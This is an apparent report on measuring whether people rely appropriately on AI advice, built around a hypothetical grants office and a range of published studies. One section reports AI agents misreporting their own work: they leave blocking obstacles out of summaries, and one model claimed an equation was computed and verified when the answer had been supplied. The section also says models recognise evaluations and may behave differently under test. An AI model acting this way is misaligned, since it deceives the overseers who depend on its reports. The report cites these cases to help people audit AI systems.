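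The models in that study are now old, and a current one could probably solve the football puzzle, but ability is still uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a commentator who writes at length about new models. This is one writer's impression, but it fits METR's results on tasks that call for judgement. For the grants office, it means that adding up forty pages of bank statements without a mistake is no evidence that the AI will understand why a claimant's sister pays the rent.

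### How longer answers raise trust

People also judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether this lets them tell if the answer is right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its internal probabilities, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

With ordinary explanations, the participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

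The researchers then varied the explanations but kept the answers the same. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had about 115 words and the short ones had 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People trusted the answer more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at spotting errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

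People also sensibly trusted an answer less when it came with "I am not sure". In cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates were noticeably better. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because most lacked the knowledge to do better even when they could see that the model was probably wrong.

The amount of overconfidence in this study may not carry over to an office. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and few participants knew the subjects. An experienced caseworker reading about a familiar benefit should do better. These conditions explain the effect of length less easily, because participants trusted the same answers more when they came with more words. Unless the office finds from its own count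 that the AI's longer justifications accompany better recommendations, caseworkers should give the length no weight.

### Checking what the AI reports about its own work

When an AI agent fetches tax records, fills in forms and writes a summary, the caseworker may see only the agent's account of what it did, which can leave out the most important fact. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that in two tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

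A buyer who looked only at general safety results could have missed this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites system card results showing that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

Agents also sometimes report work they haven't done. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026, once edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. After the user challenged this, the model found that the script had been given the expected answer instead of computing it.

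The grants office can measure omissions directly by removing the tax record from 50 old files, asking the AI to process them, and counting how many summaries mention that it is missing. If 9 summaries don't, a caseworker who reads only summaries will overlook a missing tax record nearly one time in five. The office can then add an instruction to list everything the AI could not find or open, and repeat the test. The system's logs are better evidence of completed work than its summary, since they record which files it opened.

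Test results may be too favourable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being evaluated. The office should therefore put its test claims in the normal queue, with nothing to distinguish them from real claims, and keep auditing a sample of live decisions after testing. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

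### Retesting after an update

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an office that tested its system once a year could be relying on results for a model it no longer uses. A change to the system's instructions or connected databases can matter as much as a new model. The contract should require the vendor to announce such changes and, ideally, to keep the old version running until the office has tested the new one. The office can reuse its test claims if it does not share them with the vendor, replacing some each year as eligibility rules change.

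The comparison has to be made claim by claim. Suppose the updated AI gets 860 of the 1,000 claims right, up from 850, because it corrects 60 old errors and makes 50 new ones. An improvement that small could easily be due to chance. But the 50 new errors are on claims the old version got right, where caseworkers may have learned to trust the AI.

The confidence labels also need rechecking. Suppose the new version labels 800 claims "confident" and gets 720 of them right, and labels 200 "unsure" and gets 140 right. Its total is still 860 correct, but its "confident" claims are now right 90% of the time instead of 95%, and the number of errors among them has risen from 30 to 80.

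## Measuring whether people follow AI advice when they should

The grants office now has separate records of how many claims each got right, 850 for the AI and 800 for the caseworkers. How well they do together depends on what caseworkers do when a recommendation contradicts them. Researchers usually measure this with a two-step test, in which a person gives an answer, sees the AI's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. The caseworker's own record follows the same order.

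Researchers need to record a caseworker's answer before showing the AI's advice. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the caseworker followed the advice or would have reached the same conclusion alone. For the same reason, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, score only the cases where this first answer differs from the advice.

Suppose the caseworkers' errors are independent of the AI's, so that they are right on 80% of the claims the AI gets right and also on 80% of those it gets wrong. Before they see any advice, the 1,000 claims then divide like this:

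| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Caseworker wrong | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of the 170 claims on which the caseworker switches to the AI's right answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of the 120 claims on which the caseworker keeps their own right answer despite the AI's wrong one. If these shares are 60% and 70%, the caseworkers correct 102 claims by switching and get 84 right by keeping their own answers. If they also leave unchanged the claims on which they and the AI agreed, they get 680 + 102 + 84 = 866 claims right. This counts as complementarity because it is 16 more than the 850 the AI gets right alone.

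The office needs to measure both how well people switch to right advice and how well they resist wrong advice, because making advice more persuasive can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were better at switching to right advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case. But people were worse at resisting wrong advice with these example-based explanations than with no explanation. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain.

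*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the two-step test to advice from language models. It combines the measures into a ratio, dividing how often people switch to right advice by how often they switch to wrong advice. At the grants office, this is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that caseworkers can't tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows why the ratio is worth calculating. They asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to right advice 30% of the time and kept their first answer against wrong advice 72% of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, which suggests they were mostly keeping their first answer whatever the advice, although the researchers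 took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Another group, who also saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI, switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31%, a ratio of about 1.3. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone.

### What it takes to beat the AI

Compared with following the AI every time, a caseworker gains a claim by holding firm when right and loses one by holding firm when wrong. The caseworkers therefore beat the AI only if

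120 × self-reliance > 170 × (1 − AI reliance).

Here that is 84 right overrides against 68 wrong ones, which accounts for the 16 extra claims.

A better AI makes the condition much harder to meet. If an update raised the AI's score to 950 and errors stayed independent, there would be only 40 claims that the caseworkers alone got right and 190 that the AI alone got right. Caseworkers who still switched on 60% and held firm on 70% would get 760 + 114 + 28 = 902 claims right. That is 48 fewer than the AI would get right alone, whereas the same habits added 16 before the update. To match the AI while holding firm on 70%, they would have to switch on about 85% of the claims that only the AI got right.

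The office should also check that a gain isn't due to luck. In the original example, 84 of 152 overrides were right, and a fair coin tossed 152 times gives at least that many heads about one time in nine. The same proportions in a test of 4,000 claims would be hard to attribute to chance. Scores for individual caseworkers are even less reliable, and a caseworker who never disagreed with the AI would have no score.

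### When both find the same claims hard

Assuming independent errors is optimistic, because a confusing file can confuse both the caseworker and the AI. The version of the AI that also struggles with the self-employed is right on 95% of salaried claims and 75% of self-employed ones, while the caseworkers are right on 95% and 65%. Even if errors are independent within each type of claim, both will be wrong on about 45 claims instead of 30, nearly all of them from self-employed people.

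Each additional shared error means one fewer claim that only the caseworker would have got right and one fewer that only the AI would have got right. In the next table, the caseworkers' accuracy stays at 800, the AI's at 850, and the two reliance measures at 60% and 70%.

| Both wrong | Only caseworker right | Only AI right | Best possible score | Score at 60% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 170 | 970 | 866 |
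| 45 | 105 | 155 | 955 | about 862 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 900 | 845 |
| 150 | 0 | 50 | 850 | 830 |

Once caseworkers share more than 83 errors with the AI, they do worse than the AI alone, although they are no worse at judging its advice. An office whose staff do worse than the AI should therefore check how many errors they share with it before blaming them. Training staff to question the AI can't help much if they rarely know the right answer when it is wrong.

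### Agreement, accuracy and trust

Many organisations will already have simpler figures, such as how often staff accept the AI's recommendations, but these can overstate how often people follow the AI when they need its help. In the first example, caseworkers end up agreeing with 782 of the AI's 850 right recommendations, or 92%. However, they had already reached the right answer themselves on 680 of those 850 claims. On the other 170, where they needed the AI's help, they followed its advice only 60% of the time.

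*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, ten of which checked only whether people's final answers followed right and wrong advice. This method also exaggerates over-reliance. It would count 66 of the AI's 150 wrong recommendations as wrongly accepted, but on 30 of those the caseworkers had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one on only the other 36.

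An overall agreement rate is even less informative. The caseworkers' final decisions match the AI's on 848 claims, an agreement rate of 85%. Depending on which 152 claims they overrode, they could have decided anywhere from 698 to 998 claims correctly with the same agreement rate.

Raw accuracy can improve without anyone judging the advice better. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) warns about this when researchers judge an aid, such as an explanation, by accuracy alone. For example, caseworkers who can't tell right advice from wrong and switch to the AI's answer in 60% of all disagreements would get 680 + 102 + 48 = 830 claims right. If a manager then urged them to trust the AI and they switched in 90%, they would get 680 + 153 + 12 = 845 right. That is a gain of 15 claims, but the office would have gained 20 by letting the AI decide everything.

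*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates relying on the AI too much or too little overall from failing to tell cases apart. A caseworker who can't tell cases apart and overrides the AI too often will improve by deferring more. One who overrides the AI on about the right number of claims, but chooses the wrong ones, needs better information about where the AI fails.

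Asking staff how much they trust the AI doesn't measure either fault. Trust is an attitude, and a caseworker may distrust a system but still follow it because they have forty files left. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. In the hotel review experiment, the two groups gave almost identical trust ratings, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, although one group accepted correct advice noticeably more often.

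Schoeffer and colleagues point out two problems with the two-step test. People may stick to an answer once they have given it, and in many jobs nobody decides before seeing the AI's output. If the office normally shows the recommendation alongside the file, its test may therefore underestimate how readily caseworkers follow the AI in everyday work. The office can check this by giving caseworkers similar claims in the normal format and comparing how often they accept wrong recommendations in each format.

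Published scores also come mostly from people unlike the caseworkers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. An office can use the method from this research but should not assume the scores apply to its own caseworkers.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of early experiments. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

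A supplier can truthfully advertise the first result while its customers suffer the second, as the grants office did when its caseworkers scored 838.

The results varied with the task and with whether people or the AI were better at it. When people chose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), but with only 34 such results the gain could have been chance. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The grants office has fixed options and an AI that is better at the task than the people using it, so based on these results it should expect the combination to do worse than the AI alone until its own test shows otherwise.

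Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. When classifying bird images, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI, at 73%, every time. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. There was probably room to beat the AI on the reviews too. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have been right about 88% of the time.

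An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to any one workplace. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences between studies, not chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average also depends on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022–23.

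Newer research, however, found the loss again. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. It is too uncertain, and the studies are too different, to show that the loss has grown since 2024. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

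In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of the work. This suggests that dividing claims between people and AI may help, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Individual studies do find complementarity. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone. Working with GPT-4o raised their performance by 24 percentage points on average, to above that of GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. The grants office's calculation rules out such gains by assuming that the 30 claims the human and the AI each get wrong alone would stay wrong when they work together.

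*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiments behind the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice. Only ten told participants the right answers as they went along. Results were somewhat better in those ten, especially when the AI also explained its advice (g = 0.30, against −0.31 for explanations without feedback). But no study had compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Returning the auditors' findings to the grants office's caseworkers is cheap enough to be worth trying on this evidence.

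### When combining judgements is guaranteed not to hurt

An office can't avoid this measurement by adopting a simple rule, such as asking the caseworker and the AI how sure they are and following whichever is surer. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning the two parties' stated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, including averaging them, can do worse than the *less* accurate party unless it essentially always follows the same party. This is true even when both parties are perfectly calibrated.

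A batch of 50 invented claims shows what can go wrong.

| Claims | Right answer | Caseworker | AI | Following the surer party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refuse | Refuse, 67% | Pay, 78% | Pay (wrong) |
| 5 | Pay | Refuse, 67% | Pay, 100% | Pay (right) |
| 35 | Pay | Pay, 100% | Pay, 78% | Pay (right) |

The caseworker and the AI are both calibrated. The caseworker is 67% sure on 15 claims and right on 10 of them, and the AI is 78% sure on 45 and right on 35. The caseworker gets 45 of the 50 claims right, while the AI and the rule each get 40. If we add another 50 claims with the roles reversed, the caseworker and the AI each get 85 of the 100 right, but the rule gets only 80.

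The AI's 78% is accurate as an average over 45 claims, but the AI is wrong on all ten claims where the caseworker leans the other way. Calibration describes how often the AI or the caseworker is right overall, but the office needs to know how often each is right when they disagree.

The theorem's one exception is a calibrated party that is 100% sure, which is always right and therefore safe to follow. Being 95% sure is not enough for a guarantee. The office could therefore let the AI decide and allow caseworkers to overrule it only when they are certain, as with an obvious misreading of a document.

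Peng and colleagues proved that confidence figures alone can't guarantee that combining judgements will never hurt, which doesn't mean that it usually does. Combining can be safe if the two parties' errors are independent, or if records show which decision was correct for each combination of their answers. If the office had audited enough claims like those in the table, it would know to refuse whenever the caseworker was 67% sure of refusing and the AI was 78% sure of paying, and it would get all 50 of those claims right.

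Records are also the only way to find out how often caseworkers are right when they feel certain. If caseworkers have made 100 overrides with complete certainty and all of them proved right, their true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. An error rate of 3% would fall short of the theorem's guarantee, but it would be far lower than the 45% in the two-step test.

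## Why people accept wrong advice and reject right advice

In the two-step test, caseworkers at the grants office rejected the AI's right answer on 68 claims where they needed it, and gave up their own right answer for a wrong one on another 36. The same people made both kinds of mistake, so neither general trust in the AI nor general suspicion of it can explain the result. Experiments with radiologists, other doctors and teachers point to more specific causes.

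### Counting the same evidence twice

Anyone who gets a second opinion has to judge how much it adds to what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well 227 radiologists do this. The radiologists assessed old chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

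The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their assessments about 18% of the way towards them, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions could have helped more, because a statistical formula that combined them with the radiologists' unaided assessments would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

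The average stayed flat because AI predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to their own reading and to the AI's prediction, on a scale where ideal reasoning would give each a weight of 1. The estimates were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI's prediction.

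The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though they and the AI had looked at the same image. They also gave the AI too little weight, but that error can't account for the harm, because adjusting a judgement too little in the right direction is still better than not adjusting it.

The grants office can make the same mistake. Suppose it has 100 ineligible claims and 100 eligible ones. The claim form contradicts the tax record in 80 of the ineligible claims and 40 of the eligible ones. The AI flags 90 of the ineligible claims and 30 of the eligible ones.

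| Evidence against the claim | Ineligible | Eligible | Share ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax record contradicts the form | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| AI flags the claim | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Both, if the AI's flag is independent of the tax record | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Both, if the AI has already made full use of the tax record | 78 | 26 | 75% |

In the last row, the contradiction adds no evidence beyond the flag, because the AI has already taken it into account. A caseworker who counts it again will be 86% sure that the claim is ineligible when the true probability is 75%. If the office refuses claims only when it is at least 80% sure, this caseworker will refuse all 104 claims in that row, including 26 from eligible claimants.

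Double counting can also move people's estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent, and a caseworker who has noticed an odd payslip puts the chance of fraud in that claim at 50%. The AI has seen everything the caseworker has, including the payslip, and puts the chance at 30%. If the AI is well calibrated, the caseworker should lower their estimate to 30%. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so a caseworker who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence will take it as a further sign of fraud and raise their own estimate above 50%.

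Odds of 3 to 7 are about 3.9 times as high as the usual 1 to 9. Applying the radiologists' weight of 0.26 reduces that factor to 3.9^0.26, or about 1.4, which raises the caseworker's estimate from 50% to 59%. In the radiology experiment, treating the AI as independent called for an adjustment in the wrong direction, as it does here, in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

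The AI in this experiment dates from 2019. Giving too little weight to a better AI would be a more serious mistake, but any AI that reads the same file as the caseworker will still share some of the caseworker's evidence.

People may not adjust for the overlap between an AI's prediction and other evidence, even when they are told about it. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish family doctors to assess descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. In one part of the experiment, the doctors saw both an AI prediction and the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test. The researchers told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, with a reminder below each result, and told the others that it had not. Both groups changed their estimates by almost the same amount, although correct reasoning would have produced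 a difference of 7.3 percentage points. The AI prediction and the dipstick result always agreed, so the experiment doesn't show what doctors do when a test contradicts an AI that has already used it.

### Letting a harsh mistake stand

People can also fail to correct a wrong recommendation when the right answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It was 8 for some teachers, making the score too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI, and each teacher then gave their own grade.

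| Score shown | Average distance from the fair grade, colleague's score | Average distance from the fair grade, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given it, and 0.30 points (22%) further away if they thought an AI had. That difference is adjusted for the teachers' age, experience and other characteristics, and without the adjustment it falls to 0.20 points (14%). Either way, the label made less difference than the score itself, since teachers corrected only about half of a harsh error whoever they thought had made it.

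The label made no clear difference to how teachers corrected lenient scores. The range of uncertainty includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a separate test comparing the two effects found a difference. Teachers left larger errors in lenient scores than in harsh ones, whichever label the scores carried.

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that the result occurs because people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after grading the work, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their grades. The paper is also inconsistent, because its explanation requires the AI label to raise perceived ability, but it reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios.

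The label influenced the teachers even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade and doubted that it was ethical. Its effect on harsh scores looked larger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but these differences are too uncertain to show which teachers need closer monitoring.

At the grants office, the equivalent of a harsh score is a wrong refusal, and a single figure for how often caseworkers resist wrong advice could hide a problem with wrong refusals. The caseworkers were right at first on 120 claims where the AI was wrong, and they kept their answer on 84 of them, or 70%. If 60 of the AI's wrong recommendations were refusals and 60 were payments, the caseworkers might have resisted 48 of the wrong payments but only 36 of the wrong refusals. The overall figure would still be 70%, but they would have turned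 away 24 eligible claimants they had originally meant to pay.

### Learning the wrong lesson from results

People should be able to correct misplaced trust through experience if they can see how their decisions turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients, one after another, and learned immediately whether each patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug had the same effect on both groups.

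In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100 for all patients. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated the drug's effectiveness for them at 70. They treated 56% of the other patients and rated it at 51. Their average rating for this second group was about right, but they still left nearly half of the group without a drug that worked.

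In the second experiment, the drug was useless because 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' own choices help explain why they did not learn from the results. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw 16 recover, but treated only 11 of the other 30 and saw about 8 recover. Someone who mainly remembers the recoveries that followed treatment will conclude that the drug works and that the AI classified the patients correctly. The untreated patients recovered just as often, which was evidence against both beliefs.

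These experiments do not show that the physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI, since no group saw the same labels from another source. In the same team's earlier research, members of the public made the same mistake when the researchers did not present the classification as an AI's. Vinas and colleagues also found no sign that physicians with a better opinion of AI relied on the labels more. The task was also artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and doctors can usually assume that a classification they are asked to use has been tested.

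The grants office could make the same mistake with a fraud flag that doesn't work. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent whether the AI flags them or not. If caseworkers investigate 80 out of 100 flagged claims and 20 out of 100 unflagged ones, they will typically find eight frauds among the flagged claims and two among the unflagged, and the flag will seem to work. But the fraud rate among the investigated claims is 10% in both groups. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce a difference or hide one, so the office needs to investigate a larger random sample of unflagged claims, as thoroughly as it investigates flagged ones.

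### Giving an AI less weight than a familiar test

In the main part of the Danish experiment, doctors made the opposite mistake and neglected useful information from an AI. Each doctor read descriptions of six patients, estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, saw a test result and then estimated again. For some doctors the result came from a dipstick, and for others it came from an AI that used the patient's medical history and dipstick result. The researchers stated that both tests detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients who had none, so doctors should have responded to both the same way.

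A dipstick result changed the doctors' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI result changed them by 41% less. Much of the difference came from doctors who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw AI results changed their estimate by less than three points for most patients, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

The doctors also gave negative AI results too little weight. A test that catches most infections but raises many false alarms is more informative when it is negative. For a doctor who starts at 50%, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. With the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated, a typical doctor would go to 68% after a positive dipstick and 23% after a negative one, which is close to correct, but to 65% or 35% after a positive or negative AI result. Even the doctors who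 did use the AI underweighted its negative results. As a result, doctors were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

Danish doctors learn in training that a negative result on this dipstick helps to rule out an infection. They had no such rule for the AI and did not work one out from the accuracy figures alone, although those figures contained everything they needed to do so.

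When asked what influenced them, doctors who used the AI tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data it used. Those who ignored it were more likely to say they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability, but doctors in other countries might, because Denmark rarely penalises individual doctors for mistakes. The doctors who ignored the AI did not prescribe noticeably better or worse in their real practices than those who used it, and they were no less familiar with generative AI.

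The experiment compared a new AI with an old test, so it can't separate distrust of AI from caution about anything new. Doctors might have discounted an equally accurate but unfamiliar laboratory test just as heavily. Managers whose staff ignore a new AI system should therefore not assume the staff object to AI.

### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments could detect different mistakes. The Greek teachers saw only wrong scores and the physicians saw only meaningless labels, so neither group had good advice to reject. The Danish doctors received useful information, and the main finding was that they used too little of it. The comparisons also differed, since the teachers' experiment compared an AI with a colleague and the Danish one compared an AI with a familiar test. People could easily give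 a strict AI more weight than a colleague but less than a test they have used for years.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants to find out when people rely too much on AI. It included only studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so it can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance. The most common measure in these studies was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, which exaggerates over-reliance. The review is more useful for identifying conditions that make over-reliance more or less likely.

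People follow wrong advice more readily when they are overloaded, short of time or unable to check it easily. Expertise in the task reduces this tendency but doesn't eliminate it. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. People's response to advice also depends on whether they see it before or after making their own judgement.

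High stakes do not reliably make people more careful with AI advice, although the evidence is thin. In a simulation with 40 people, those in the high-risk group trusted an imperfect warning system more than the other participants did. In a hiring experiment, emphasising people's responsibility for the decision had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, but telling them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more.

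The direction of the AI's advice matters too, but people don't consistently accept bad news from an AI more readily than good news. The teachers deferred more to an AI when it was harsh, and the Danish doctors did not give its reassuring results the extra weight they deserved. The radiologists, however, lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and became more accurate. An office therefore can't predict from these studies whether its staff will let through more wrong refusals or more wrong payments.

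People's trust also depends on how they learned what the AI can do. Those who first see its strengths later rely on it too much, while those who first see its weaknesses underestimate it. In a study of 9,000 people who had to identify aircraft, those who knew least about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it most appropriately. But information about an AI's accuracy is not always enough for people to use it well. The radiologists saw the AI's performance figures and fifty example cases before they began, and still misjudged how to use its predictions.

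Three of the studies in the review found no automation bias. Their participants mostly accepted advice that matched what they already thought and resisted advice that didn't, which could produce both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same person. Romeo and Conti argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists in another study rated an AI's advice as poor and followed it anyway. Both may be right, since people can be influenced by advice they think is poor and still be influenced most by advice they agree with.

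Telling caseworkers in general to trust the AI more, or less, reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The grants office would learn more by reviewing the 68 claims on which caseworkers rejected right advice and the 36 on which they accepted wrong advice. For each claim, the office would record whether the AI had recommended refusal, its level of confidence, and whether it had relied on a document the caseworker had already considered.

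## Checking AI influence where no answer is plainly right

Suppose the grants office also runs a hardship fund for farmers, whose incomes rise and fall with the seasons. The rules let caseworkers judge a farmer's income on either the last three months or the last twelve. A caseworker who prefers three months switches to twelve after the AI recommends it. The office can't score the switch as over-reliance or as appropriate reliance, because the auditors would accept either choice.

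Many choices in policy, strategy and research have no plainly right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) points out that the usual definitions of over-reliance assume a ground truth, but that as AI takes over work a computer can check, experts spend more of their time on decisions that have no ground truth. A finance ministry using AI to help choose between two forecasting methods may have good arguments for both and never find out which was better, but it can still find out how much the AI influenced its choice.

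### Changing the AI's lean at random

The two-step test can show whether people switch to the AI's option, but only if they have a view before they see which one it favours. A more general method is to randomly assign people to an AI that favours one option or an AI that favours the other, and measure how much the two groups' choices differ.

The office could try this on copies of 200 old farm claims, so that no farmer's payment depends on a coin flip.

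| Caseworker's choice | AI favours three months (100 claims) | AI favours twelve months (100 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 70 | 40 |
| Twelve months | 30 | 60 |

Switching the AI's lean to three months raised the share of caseworkers choosing that option from 40% to 70%, an effect of 30 percentage points. The caseworkers agreed with the AI on 130 of the 200 claims, or 65%. When the AI favours each option equally often, the agreement rate is 50% plus half the effect, so even an AI with no influence would have 50% agreement. If nobody opposes the AI out of contrariness, its lean determined 30% of the choices, and the other 70% would have been the same whichever option it favoured. With only 200 claims, the true effect could plausibly be from about 17 to 43 points.

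This measures influence, which is not necessarily harmful. The AI may have given the caseworkers an argument they would still find convincing a month later. To judge whether the advice was good, the office needs another standard, such as whether the advice fits the decision-maker's values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used that standard in a study of everyday dilemmas. Its AI advisers matched each participant's values in the decision they recommended, the reasons they gave, or both. A public office would have to use the fund's stated aims instead of a caseworker's personal values. If the fund exists to help farmers through sudden losses, three months is probably the better choice.

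### The Anthropic trial

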